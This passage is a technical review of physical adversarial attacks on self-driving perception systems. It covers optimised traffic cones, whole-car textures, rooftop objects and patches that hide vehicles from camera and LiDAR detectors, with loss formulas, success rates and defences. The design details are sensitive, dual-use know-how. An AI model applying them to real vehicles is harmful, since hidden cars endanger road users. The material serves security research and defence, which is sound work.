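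Success rates ranged from 91% to 100% across the types of object, each tested on 100 KITTI scenes. A control cone, deformed randomly by a similar amount, escaped detection in 8% of scenes, so optimisation accounts for nearly the whole effect.

However, this result does not show that the object would work on any street, because the method assumes that the attacker has recorded images and point clouds of the target road and optimises the object against that background. Within such known scenes, averaging over small turns and shifts made the cone robust to the approaching vehicle's position, with success above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres and sideways offsets of up to 10 centimetres.

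In a driving simulator, an Apollo vehicle hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none. All runs used the same single-lane road. The group also placed a miniature printed cone at 20 positions in front of a real camera and LiDAR, and both networks missed it at 18 of them. They missed the normal cone at only one.

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a possible defence, but warned that an object's shape could affect radar too. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a later attack in which a single type of passive object misled cameras, LiDAR and radar.

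### AdvMTO: one cone across current and past frames

The studies so far treat each frame separately, although many newer detectors also use earlier frames. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed a traffic cone to fool such detectors. Like MSF-ADV's cone, it hides itself rather than a car, so the results don't show whether a rooftop object could hide a car from these detectors.

Cui and colleagues represent the cone with 15,819 small flat discs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. This technique, called 2D Gaussian splatting, lets them produce camera images and LiDAR returns from the same model. They can recolour the discs or move them by up to 10 centimetres at right angles to the surface.

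Cui and colleagues optimised a separate version of the cone for each of three detectors and added it only to the front camera's images. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction use six cameras and LiDAR, with nine and ten earlier LiDAR sweeps respectively. BEVFormer uses only cameras, and in these tests it used 17 to 22 earlier frames.

The cone stays in one place while the sensor vehicle moves, so earlier LiDAR sweeps hit different parts of it. Cui and colleagues recalculated the returns for each sweep from the sensor's position at the time. For BEVFormer, they also calculated how the cone's colours in earlier images affected the current detection, and used this to improve the colours.

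#### Tests on unseen scenes

Cui and colleagues fixed each detector's cone before testing it on nuScenes scenes they had not used to design or select it. They started with 150 scenes and three positions in each, all 6.5 metres ahead of the vehicle and at most 25 centimetres off centre. They kept the 181 placements, in 86 scenes, where all three detectors found the unaltered cone. This supports a claim of universality across streets, but only for a narrow range of positions and for cones that all three detectors initially found. They did not optimise a single cone for all three detectors, or report how well a cone designed for one detector worked on another.

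An attack succeeds if the highest confidence for a cone within a metre of the true position falls from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. The comparison includes a version of MSF-ADV that Cui and colleagues adapted to produce one mesh for all scenes.

| Detector | Adapted MSF-ADV | Colour only | Shape only | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 72.5% | 100% | 33.8% | 100% |
| BEVFusion | 3.0% | 22.9% | 60.2% | 80.7% |
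| BEVFormer | 41.9% | 85.5% | – | – |

Both kinds of change together lowered the average confidence of DeepInteraction from 0.54 to 0.02 and that of BEVFusion from 0.44 to 0.18. Changing only the colour lowered BEVFormer's average confidence from 0.79 to 0.10.

MSF-ADV did much worse here than in its original tests, which suggests that a universal shape is harder to find than a separate shape for each scene. However, the detectors were also different, and the adapted method made only 133 updates to each mesh, compared with about 1,000 steps per scene in the original. The adapted MSF-ADV also could not change colours, so the comparison with AdvMTO does not isolate the effect of the method.

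As a control, Cui and colleagues used random colours that changed the image by a similar amount, as measured by a standard metric of visual difference. With these colours, average confidence was 0.56 for DeepInteraction, 0.45 for BEVFusion and 0.82 for BEVFormer, slightly higher than with the unaltered cone. The effect of the optimised colours therefore comes from their design. There is no equivalent control with random shapes, which would be most useful for BEVFusion, where shape had more effect than colour.

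#### The effect of earlier frames

Earlier frames helped BEVFormer find the cone when they showed its normal colours. The attack succeeded in 71% of placements when only the current frame showed the altered cone, compared with 86% when every frame did. Accounting for earlier frames during optimisation raised the number of successes only from 152 to 155 out of 181, a difference that could be due to chance.

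The method used to simulate earlier LiDAR sweeps also affected the measured success rate. Against BEVFusion, the same object succeeded in 59% of placements when Cui and colleagues copied the current returns into every earlier sweep, and in 82% when they calculated the returns separately for each sweep.

#### Which sensor mattered more

Cui and colleagues also ran the kind of substitution test that the EPNet tests lacked. They showed one sensor the finished cone, altered in both colour and shape, while the other recorded the normal cone.

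| Detector | Altered image only | Altered LiDAR only | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 181 of 181 | 51 of 181 | 181 of 181 |
| BEVFusion | 44 of 180 | 116 of 180 | 148 of 180 |

The image has the larger effect in DeepInteraction, as in EPNet and MMF. BEVFusion shows the opposite, so images are not always the weaker input in camera-LiDAR fusion. Using earlier LiDAR sweeps can't explain the difference by itself, because DeepInteraction uses one more sweep than BEVFusion.

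In a separate test, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the cones at 6.5 metres and three headings, then changed their positions and angles. DeepInteraction's average confidence stayed at or below about 0.05 in every case. BEVFormer's average confidence rose from 0.07 at 6.5 metres to 0.60 at 10 metres, and to more than 0.5 when they turned the cone by 45 degrees.

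## Whole-vehicle textures against multi-camera 3D detectors

A camera-only detector gets no laser returns, so an attacker can target it by changing the host car's surface without changing its shape. The simplest change is a printed patch, but a patch works only where a camera can see it. A patch on the driver's door is hidden from the other side of the car and looks like a thin strip from directly ahead. BEVCA, a method by Lyu and colleagues, therefore covers the whole car.

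Some part of a full texture is always in view, but which part depends on the viewpoint. The texture on each side of the car therefore has to fool the detector when the opposite side is hidden.

Full coverage also makes the texture less universal. Each pixel in the flat texture image maps to a particular spot on a particular car, so the pattern stretches and lands in the wrong places on a different body. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to optimise the texture again for another class of vehicle. They report results only for the Audi E-Tron, so any universality they show is across streets and viewpoints, not host cars.

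### Six images, one map

The six cameras on a nuScenes vehicle have slightly overlapping fields of view, so a car at the edge of one image may also appear in the neighboring one. BEVFormer merges the images by looking up image features for each cell of a ground map. BEVDet instead estimates how far away each image feature is and places it on the map at that distance. Both then detect cars on the map.

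Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* that the bird's-eye-view map helps with accidental faults but not with deliberate attacks. When they switched off three of the six cameras, BEVFormer still did better than DETR3D, a multi-camera detector without a map, on objects where camera views overlap. But when they changed every pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, BEVFormer's mean AP (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.370 to 0.063, one of the lowest scores among the camera-only detectors.

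Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to the map because the attack altered the image features of BEVFormer and DETR3D by almost the same amount. In one example they visualised, the attack produced strong signals in empty parts of the map, and the detector turned these signals into false boxes.

### Universal patches before full textures

Zhu and colleagues also tested patches that covered a small share of each object's box in the image. They compared patches optimised separately for every object in every frame with universal patches, one for each category, such as cars or pedestrians. The table shows mean AP over all categories with patches covering 5% of the box.

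| Detector | No patch | A patch for each object | One patch per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.292 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| BEVDepth | 0.332 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| DETR3D | 0.347 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.049 | 0.198 |
| BEVFusion (with LiDAR) | 0.685 | 0.391 | 0.643 |

The universal patch was almost as damaging as the individual ones against BEVDet, but much weaker against BEVFormer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that BEVFormer's use of earlier frames makes it harder to find one pattern that works throughout a dataset. This could explain why BEVFormer held up better than DETR3D, but DETR3D, which doesn't use earlier frames, also resisted the universal patch better than the individual ones.

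These patches were not physically realistic, because the software pasted each one at the centre of the object's image and scaled it to fit, whichever side of the car the camera saw. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) describes a universal patch with the same placement, tested on images not used to design it.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also fixed patches to the objects' surfaces in three dimensions and kept them unchanged throughout a scene. They measured the effect with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mean AP with errors in properties such as position and size. At the 5% patch size, BEVDet's score fell from 0.372 to 0.127 and BEVFormer's from 0.479 to 0.350. Each object had its own patches, optimised for that scene, so the patches were universal only across the frames of one drive.

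Wang, Li and He published a unified framework for patch attacks on camera-based 3D detectors in 2025. According to Lyu and colleagues, it uses the car's 3D position to make a patch look consistent across camera views, and optimises the patch to lower detection scores. When Lyu and colleagues applied the released pattern to their simulated Audi, the AP of the largest BEVFormer model was 0.601, compared with 0.618 for ordinary paint. They attribute the weak effect to the small area the patches cover. However, they did not re-optimise the pattern for the Audi or their simulated scenes, so the result shows that the pattern transfers poorly to a new setting, not necessarily that the method is weak.

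Universal patches can have a large effect under favourable conditions. In a comparison in *SABER*, a universal patch placed on the nearest vehicle in each view, where other objects seldom block it, had a success rate of 61% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

### Adv3D: a textured car that hides its neighbours

In *Adv3D*, Li, Lian and Chen (2023) textured a whole car, but aimed to lower the detector's confidence in every object around it as well as in the car itself.

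Li and colleagues represented the car as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives a colour and a density for each point in space. A renderer combines these values along each pixel's line of sight to produce a realistic image of the car from any position. They optimised only the colours and kept the density fixed, so the car kept its normal shape. During optimisation, they pasted the car into nuScenes training images at random positions and angles. They then tested the texture on the 150 validation scenes, so their results cover unseen streets as well as varied poses.

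Pasting a car with the optimised texture into the scenes lowered BEVDet's mean AP from 0.307 to 0.132. An ordinary car pasted into the same scenes lowered it to 0.234, about 42% of the total drop. Li and colleagues attribute this to the added car blocking the view of real objects and, if detected, counting as a false positive because it isn't in the labels. The optimised texture accounts for the remaining drop of 0.102.

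*SABER* criticises this baseline and adds that Adv3D places two cars in each view, which block much of the scene. The criticism about blocking is fair for the raw drop in performance, but less so for the comparison with an ordinary car, which blocks just as much.

Li and colleagues also tried texturing only part of the car to make it look less suspicious. Mean AP was 0.148 with only the front textured, 0.149 with a side and 0.151 with the rear, close to the 0.132 for full coverage. This is surprising if partial textures fail whenever the car turns, since the front and rear can't both face a camera. Each textured part may wrap far enough around the car to stay partly visible from other directions.

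The textures transferred well between detectors. Textures designed against four other detectors lowered BEVDet's mean AP to between 0.140 and 0.148, almost as far as the texture designed against BEVDet itself.

The adversarial object in *SABER* also affects neighbouring cars, but it is a 2-metre-tall cylinder standing on the ground beside the host car. It doesn't have to fit the car's bodywork, so it avoids the main limit on textures. The researchers optimised its shape and colours on the nuScenes training frames and tested it on the validation frames, placing it 10 centimetres from one rear corner of the host car.

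Their success rate compares the optimised cylinder with a plain grey one, so it already excludes most of the effect of having any object there. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the optimised cylinder hid 52% of the cars that BEVDet found beside the plain one, and 32% of those that BEVFormer found. Unrealistic occlusion can make an attack look considerably stronger than it is. When the simulation ignored objects that should have blocked the view of the cylinder, the rates rose to 66% and 47%.

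### BEVCA: making the car's place on the map look empty

Lyu and colleagues aim to hide the textured car itself. Their method compares each simulated scene with and without the car, and changes the texture until the detector's map looks similar in both.

It begins by drawing the same texture in all six camera images. Earlier texture methods put the car at the centre of a single image, where the renderer needs only one camera position. In a multi-camera scene, the simulator gives the position of each camera on the sensor vehicle and the positions of both vehicles in the world. Lyu and colleagues combine these to work out where each camera is relative to the host car:

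$$\Phi_r = T_{\text{car} \leftarrow \text{world}}\; T_{\text{world} \leftarrow \text{sensor vehicle}}\; \Phi_{\text{cam}}$$

Here $\Phi_{\text{cam}}$ is the camera's position and direction on the sensor vehicle, each $T$ converts between coordinate systems, and $\Phi_r$ is the camera's position and direction relative to the host car. The renderer uses $\Phi_r$ to draw the textured car in each image. If the car straddles two images, both show the same texture from slightly different positions. A second network adds shadows and other effects of the surroundings. The optimisation updates a single texture shared by all views, even when different views require conflicting changes.

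The six images then go into BEVFormer, which builds its map, $B_{\text{adv}}$. Lyu and colleagues build another map, $B_{\text{no}}$, from the same scene without the host car. The difference between the maps shows how the car affects each part of them. They measure its average size over a region $M$ around the car's true position:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \left| B_{\text{adv},i} - B_{\text{no},i} \right|$$

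In this formula, $|M|$ is the number of map values in the region that differ at all. Lowering the loss makes the region look more like empty road. A separate penalty discourages abrupt colour changes between neighbouring texture pixels.

The region extends 15 metres nearer and 15 metres farther than the car, and 15 degrees to each side. For a car 20 metres away, that is a wedge of about 314 square metres, or 3% of a map that reaches 51.2 metres in each direction. Lyu and colleagues write that the car occupies about 3% of the map, but the car covers about 0.1%, so their figure better matches the masked region. The restricted loss therefore still includes a lot of road around the car.

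The designer needs the car's exact position and a matching empty scene only while making the texture, and both are easy to obtain in a simulator.

### Why the restriction matters

Lyu and colleagues optimised several textures against the largest BEVFormer model, each with a loss based on a different part of the detector. The table gives the AP for cars on that model ("base") and on a smaller one that they did not use in designing the textures. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

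| Target of the loss | Base | Small |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary paint) | 0.618 | 0.721 |
| Final detection scores | 0.564 | 0.683 |
| Features in the detection stage | 0.471 | 0.603 |
| Image features before the map | 0.392 | 0.564 |
| The whole map | 0.612 | 0.704 |
| The car's part of the map | 0.191 | 0.285 |

Targeting the whole map had almost no effect, but targeting only the car's part of it lowered the base model's AP by more than two thirds. Lyu and colleagues explain that signals from the rest of the map outweigh those from the small part that depends on the texture.

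The weighting of the two losses may also explain some of the gap between 0.612 and 0.191. If most of the difference lies near the car, averaging it over the whole map makes that loss much smaller, while the penalty on abrupt colour changes stays the same size. The penalty could then dominate and produce a smooth but ineffective texture. Lyu and colleagues don't mention adjusting the weighting for this comparison.

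The weak result for detection scores is also specific to this setup. Adv3D, which lowers detection confidence directly, reduced the mean AP of a base-size BEVFormer from 0.417 to 0.238, although this drop includes the effect of adding a car to the scene.

### Textures designed for 2D detectors

Researchers had already designed full-car textures to attack detectors that draw 2D boxes on single images. Lyu and colleagues put five of these textures on the Audi and tested them against BEVFormer. The "two-task" columns give results for versions of BEVFormer that also label areas of the map.

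| Finish | Base | Small | Tiny | Base, two-task | Small, two-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 0.618 | 0.721 | 0.514 | 0.750 | 0.634 |
| FCA | 0.593 | 0.696 | 0.512 | 0.721 | 0.595 |
| DTA | 0.578 | 0.663 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.591 |
| ACTIVE | 0.559 | 0.664 | 0.433 | 0.682 | 0.588 |
| RAUCA | 0.562 | 0.682 | 0.479 | 0.689 | 0.576 |
| CNCA | 0.567 | 0.626 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.523 |
| BEVCA | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 0.331 |

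On the base model, the five textures reduced AP to between 0.559 and 0.593, a relative drop of 4% to 10%. They also serve as rough controls for BEVCA, because they are striking patterns made for another purpose. The most effective one lowered AP by 0.059, compared with 0.427 for BEVCA, so a striking pattern alone probably explains little of BEVCA's effect.

The comparison is still uneven because Lyu and colleagues used the textures as released, without optimising them again for 3D detection, but designed BEVCA against the base model itself. The result shows that existing 2D textures transfer poorly to this detector, but not how well the older methods would work if applied to the 3D task.

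The other columns give a fairer comparison, because neither BEVCA nor the 2D textures were designed against those detectors. On average, their AP was 36% lower with BEVCA than with CNCA, the strongest of the older textures. The reduction ranged from 54% on the small model to only 6% on the tiny one.

All these detectors belong to the BEVFormer family. Lyu and colleagues found some evidence of broader transfer in tests on three networks that mark which parts of the map contain vehicles. BEVCA roughly halved the overlap between the marked and true areas, for example from 0.509 to 0.253 for Lift-Splat-Shoot. CNCA lowered the same score to 0.306, so 2D textures can also considerably reduce the accuracy of some map-based networks. The tests on a real car also included BEVDet.

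### The gap between real and simulated images

The base model, trained on real photographs, scored an AP of 0.309 on the simulated Audi in ordinary paint. Lyu and colleagues then briefly trained it further on simulated scenes, which doubled its AP to 0.618.

BEVCA lowered the original model's AP to 0.080, a relative drop of 74%, compared with 69% for the adapted model. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the adaptation. The 2D textures look stronger on the original model, where CNCA lowered AP to 0.227, a relative drop of 27%, compared with 8% on the adapted model.

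FCA slightly raised the AP of three unadapted models, from 0.324 to 0.336 for the small model, from 0.243 to 0.263 for the tiny model and from 0.333 to 0.337 for the small two-task model. An adversarial texture is unlikely to make a car easier to find, so differences of up to 0.02 in these tests may be noise.

### Defences that have learned one texture

Simple image processing gave little protection. Strong blurring of the camera images raised the base model's AP under attack from 0.191 to 0.283 and barely affected its AP with ordinary paint. Lyu and colleagues write that severe JPEG compression can also weaken the attack slightly, but in their own results the strongest setting lowered AP under attack to 0.113, making the attack stronger.

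Further training was much more effective. Lyu and colleagues simulated 500 samples of the car with the BEVCA texture, using camera settings different from those in the test, and trained each network on them.

| Network | Ordinary paint | BEVCA | BEVCA after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
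| Lift-Splat-Shoot (overlap) | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |

The base model recovered almost completely, but the small model regained less than half of what it had lost and the tiny one about a quarter. After the training, Lift-Splat-Shoot did better on the adversarial car than it had on the ordinary car beforehand. This suggests that some of the gain came from seeing more simulated images of any kind. Training a second copy on 500 extra images of the car in ordinary paint would have separated this effect from the effect of seeing the adversarial texture.

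The more serious problem is that the training and test images show the same texture. Lyu and colleagues don't report optimising a new texture against the retrained detectors. An AP of 0.615 shows that BEVFormer can learn to recognise a car in this particular pattern, but gives little indication of how it would handle a new one.

Li and colleagues retrained BEVDet on images of one Adv3D car, then tested it on that car's texture and on another made in the same way. Retraining raised the detector's mean AP on the familiar texture from 0.132 to 0.181. Its mean AP on the other texture was 0.130, so the training gave no measurable protection against a new design.

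Fixed road posters also mostly stop working once detectors have trained on them. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* compares an earlier universal poster with its own varied posters, which resemble ordinary road surface. Both kinds create false cars rather than hide real ones. The universal poster produced a false car within 2 metres of its centre in 91% of attempts against BEVDet and 83% against BEVFormer. After the detectors were briefly trained further on images containing the poster, its success rate fell below 2%. The varied posters still succeeded in about 20% of attempts after the detectors had trained on examples of them.

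But the varied posters are less universal than the single one. Posters straight from the generator succeeded in 23% of attempts against BEVDet, while laying a photograph of a real car flat on the road succeeded in 30%. The generated posters reached 63% only after the researchers adjusted each one to its scene. These figures are all for posters 7 to 10 metres from the sensor vehicle, almost directly ahead or behind.

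A stronger test of BEVCA's defence would be to repeat the texture optimisation against the retrained BEVFormer, as Tu and colleagues did with their rooftop shapes in 2020.

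## Why one object fails from some viewpoints

A moving vehicle records the cars around it from constantly changing positions, and some researchers have argued that this movement is itself a defence. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, made the argument for stop signs and a camera detector that draws two-dimensional boxes. The same steps apply to a car with an object on its roof:

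1. The attacker chooses the pattern but not the camera's position, and the recorded pixels change with distance and angle.
2. A pattern works within a narrow range of distances and loses its effect outside it.
3. An approaching vehicle passes through many distances and angles, so most of its frames fall outside that range.
4. The driving software can combine frames, for instance by a rolling majority vote, so a few wrong frames do little harm.

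Lu and colleagues altered pictures of stop signs using three standard methods, each of which optimises one picture for one view. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the ordinary signs but only 29% of those altered with an iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the ordinary signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect at that distance.

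Greater distance did not always help the detector. With one set of coarser patterns, designed against a traffic-sign classifier, YOLO found 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it found 7%, compared with 30%. This test used only 30 signs, but the result fits Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a pattern is most effective at one particular distance, not necessarily the shortest.

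Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They had much less evidence on angle. In the laboratory, one altered sign fooled the detector from a single angle at about 20 centimetres, and they said they still needed to test angle properly.

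These experiments show that patterns designed for one view are fragile. As Lu and colleagues acknowledged, the experiments don't rule out a pattern designed for many views. In October 2017, the group's *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* gave a further reason to doubt that one could be made. A detector has to find its own box around the sign and can't place it exactly, so a pattern also has to survive small shifts of the box. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that fooled two standard detectors across image sequences, although the changes to the sign had to be large. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then described posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and angles.

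The majority vote is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Lu and colleagues expected the detector to be correct in many early frames of every approach, because the attacks they tested generally weakened with distance. If an object works best at long range, the detector misses its target in those early frames, and the vote delays the first detection.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the argument by including the changes of view in the design. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the texture $x'$ that solves

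$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original texture, and $t$ turns a texture into an image of the object from a randomly chosen view. $T$ is the distribution of views. $P$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to a chosen false label $y$. $d$ measures how different the altered object looks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference.

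To hide a car, a designer can replace the false label with the detection loss used earlier and average that loss over both scenes and views. Averaging over scenes alone is not enough. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal patterns for photographs did not automatically keep working after changes such as rotation.

Athalye and colleagues estimated the average from samples. At each step they rendered the object in 40 views, worked out how each texture pixel affected the result in each view, and changed the texture according to the average effect. To save time, they reused up to 80% of the views in the next step.

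The best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs taken from different positions, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognised a turtle twice. The classifier labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended false label, in 59 of 100 photographs. Athalye and colleagues also made 200 simulated objects, which received the chosen false label in 83% of views on average, although some received it far less often.

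The experiments are stronger evidence against the argument about angle than against the argument about distance. The simulated camera could view the object from any direction, but its distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. Distance varied by a factor of 3 in Lu and colleagues' photographs, and it varies by a factor of 10 when a vehicle approaches a car from 50 metres to 5. The turtle also only had to fool a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, whereas an object on a car has to suppress every adequate detection box.

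An object that has been optimised successfully works well on average over the sampled range, but it may still work badly from some viewpoints. Suppose a designer samples distances evenly between 5 and 40 metres. Only one sample in seven is within 10 metres, so an object that never works there can still succeed in 86% of views. Sampling near views more often would reduce the problem.

Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for views outside the range. They also found that a larger variety of views generally required larger changes to the object. If the variety is too great for the permitted changes, no successful object exists. A rooftop mesh doesn't have to look unaltered, but its size limits restrict the designer in a similar way.

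### How many laser lines reach the object

A LiDAR records a rooftop object along a few horizontal lines, and both their number and their position on the object depend on distance. Cheng and colleagues describe the Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor used for KITTI, as having lines about 0.4° apart, from 2° above the horizontal to 24.8° below it. The sensor on KITTI's recording car is about 1.73 metres above the road. At a distance $d$, a point at height $h$ therefore appears at an angle of

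$$\theta = \arctan\frac{h - 1.73}{d}$$

The tallest object allowed in Tu and colleagues' design is 1 metre high. If it sits on a roof 1.5 metres high, 10 metres from the sensor, its bottom is at −1.3° and its top at 4.4°. The sensor's highest laser line is at 2°, so the sensor scans only the lower 3.3° of the object, with about eight lines. At that distance the highest line passes 2.08 metres above the road, so the sensor doesn't record the top 0.4 metres of the object.

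At 40 metres, the object extends from −0.3° to 1.1°. The sensor can record its full height, but only three or four lines hit it. The table gives the same calculation for four distances and treats the back of the host car as a flat wall 1.5 metres high.

| Distance | Height scanned | Lines on object | Lines on car | Object's share of lines | Gap between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.4 m | 11–12 | 41 | 22% | 3 cm |
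| 10 m | 0.6 m | 8 | 21 | 28% | 7 cm |
| 20 m | 0.9 m | 6–7 | 10–11 | 38% | 14 cm |
| 40 m | 1.0 m | 3–4 | 5 | 40% | 28 cm |

At 5 metres, the sensor records only the bottom 40 centimetres of the object, so changes to the upper part have no effect. The detector also receives 41 scan lines from the car itself, which counteract the object's effect. The object's share of the scan lines almost doubles by 40 metres, which may be one reason some objects work better on distant cars.

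Distance also limits which details matter. At 40 metres the lines are 28 centimetres apart, so a dent 15 centimetres high may fall between two of them and go undetected. If the sensor vehicle's nose dips by 0.2° as it brakes, every line moves by half a gap and hits a different part of the object. A shape that works at long range therefore needs features large enough to have an effect even when the lines move. Making objects robust to such physical changes is difficult enough that researchers have developed separate methods for it, including AE-Morpher.

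As distance increases, the number of points on the object falls faster than the number of lines, because the pulses within each line also spread out. At four times the distance, each line places about a quarter as many points on the object. Increasing the distance from 10 metres to 40 therefore reduces the lines from about eight to between three and four, and the points by a factor of about nine.

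The exact figures apply only to this sensor and these heights. A sensor mounted higher, or with lines reaching further above the horizontal, would record more of the object at close range.

### Fine patterns and distant cameras

A camera records colour in far more detail than a LiDAR records shape, but that detail also fades with distance. If a door 1 metre wide covers 240 pixels at 5 metres, it covers 30 at 40 metres. A stripe 1 centimetre wide shrinks from 2.4 pixels to 0.3. Each pixel then averages about three neighbouring stripes into one colour, and the pattern disappears.

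This fits the difference between fine and coarse patterns on Lu and colleagues' signs. Coarse patterns also have limits at close range, where a single block of colour can fill much of the image of a door, and the whole pattern may extend beyond the area the detector processes at once.

Sampling many distances isn't enough to solve the problem, because the texture has to fit patterns of several sizes on the same surface. The coarse pattern that works at 40 metres limits the average colour of each block, and the fine pattern that works at 5 metres has to stay within those limits.

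In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that textures did not consistently become more effective with distance, even though the detector became weaker. They attributed this to the loss of detail.

### Hidden sides and passing traffic

A rooftop object, like a textured car, hides its far side from the sensor. A dent on the front of the mesh does nothing when the sensor is behind the car, so the designer needs effective features all around the object.

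Hidden surfaces also complicate the optimisation. Liu and colleagues, whose full-car textures transfer between image detectors, point out that a strong pattern on one part of the car has no effect when that part is hidden. If the optimisation concentrates the effect in a few small areas, turning the car can remove most of it. They added a step that accounts for which parts of the texture are visible, and randomly switched off some of the texture during optimisation to spread the effect over the whole car.

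Other vehicles can also hide the object, though placing it on the roof, as Tu and colleagues did, makes this less likely. Suppose an ordinary car, also 1.5 metres high, is 10 metres from the sensor and the host car is 10 metres beyond that. The lowest line of sight over the nearer car's roof reaches the host car 1.27 metres above the road. The nearer car therefore hides most of the host car's body from the sensor, but not the rooftop object.

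In that situation, the blocking car probably helps the attacker because it removes most of the host car's own LiDAR points, which would otherwise help the detector find the car despite the object. The effect is the opposite for a texture on the doors, because the nearer car hides much of the pattern. A lorry in the same place would hide both the roof and the doors, and neither attack would matter because the detector would have little evidence of the host car anyway.

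### The effect of range on the detector

The detector itself responds differently to near and distant cars. Tu and colleagues showed this with an overhead map for each detector, plotting the success of their rooftop objects across the area in front of the sensor.

The attack's success rate against PointRCNN was close to zero for cars near the sensor and rose substantially with distance. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the detector proposing one box per point, which gives a nearby car hundreds of boxes and a distant car far fewer.

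A car quickly becomes harder to hide as the number of good boxes grows. If the object suppresses each good box independently with a probability of 99%, it hides a car with 20 boxes 82% of the time, but a car with 500 boxes less than 1% of the time. Real boxes are not independent, because neighbouring points have similar surroundings and their scores tend to rise and fall together. The chance of hiding a nearby car is therefore higher than this calculation gives, but it still falls as the number of boxes grows.

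Tu and colleagues write that the map verifies their explanation. The map is consistent with the explanation, but other things also change as distance increases. The sensor records more of the object's height, the object supplies a larger share of the laser lines, and the detector's confidence in the car is lower even without the object. A better test would keep the car at one distance and randomly delete some of its points, leaving the points on the object unchanged. If the attack succeeded more often as the number of proposals fell, the explanation would have much stronger support.

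Geometry can't be the whole explanation, because two versions of PIXOR gave different results on the same laser returns from the same host cars. Cars close to the sensor were the easiest to hide from PIXOR (density) and the hardest to hide from the original PIXOR. The two versions use the same main network, but PIXOR (density) records the density of points in each cell, while the original records only whether the cell is occupied.

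Tu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the precision of the input. Near the sensor there are many points, so density cells can take many values, and a small change in the object's shape alters them. An occupancy cell has the same value whether it contains one point or thirty, so extra points give the designer no further control. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as speculation. If each map shows the object made for that detector, the different shapes may also account for some of the difference.

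The pattern matters for the argument about majority votes. A vehicle using PointRCNN could miss the host car in many frames before getting close enough to detect it reliably. A vehicle using PIXOR (density) would be more likely to detect the car early, but its misses would come at close range, when there is least time to brake. Software that keeps tracking cars after the detector loses them might cope with the second situation, but it can't track a car that was never detected.

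### Conflicting changes from different views

Even when a suitable texture exists, averaging over views may not find it, because a change that lowers the detector's confidence from one angle can raise it from another. Liang and colleagues studied this problem for textures that cover a whole car.

At each step of the optimisation, the designer renders the car from several views and computes a gradient for each. The gradient lists how a small change to each texture point would alter the loss. The usual method adds the gradients and uses the sum to update the texture. Liang and colleagues identified two problems with this method.

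One reason is that near views update more of the texture than distant ones. A car at 5 metres covers about nine times as many pixels as the same car at 15 metres, the longest distance tested, and about 64 times as many as at 40 metres. The near view therefore updates most of the visible texture points, whereas the distant view updates only scattered ones and leaves those between them unchanged. Near views can so dominate the total update, but perhaps by less than the pixel counts suggest, since each pixel may affect the detector more when the car is small.

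Their remedy, nearest gradient calibration, copies the gradient of each sampled point to nearby points that the view missed. The distant view then changes a continuous patch of texture instead of isolated dots. The copying has to stay local. When Liang and colleagues increased the permitted distance, the attack improved at first and then weakened, because gradients spread to parts of the car where they didn't apply.

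The other problem is conflict between angles. Opposing changes partly cancel, as they do when a designer combines several detectors. Similar views cause the opposite trouble, because ten nearly identical gradients add up to one very large change. Liang and colleagues sort the views by loss, so that the view in which the attack is weakest comes first. From each later gradient $g_i$ they remove whatever overlaps with the earlier ones:

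$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp} \rVert^2}\, g_j^{\perp}$$

They then average the adjusted gradients. For example, suppose the gradient for view A, the harder one, would make the door 3 units darker, and the bonnet has no effect in that view. The gradient for view B would make the door 2 units lighter and the bonnet 2 units darker. The last two columns give the estimated reduction in each view's loss from the combined change.

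| Method | Change to door | Change to bonnet | Benefit for view A | Benefit for view B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | 1 darker | 2 darker | 3 | 2 |
| Remove the overlap, then add | 3 darker | 2 darker | 9 | −2 |

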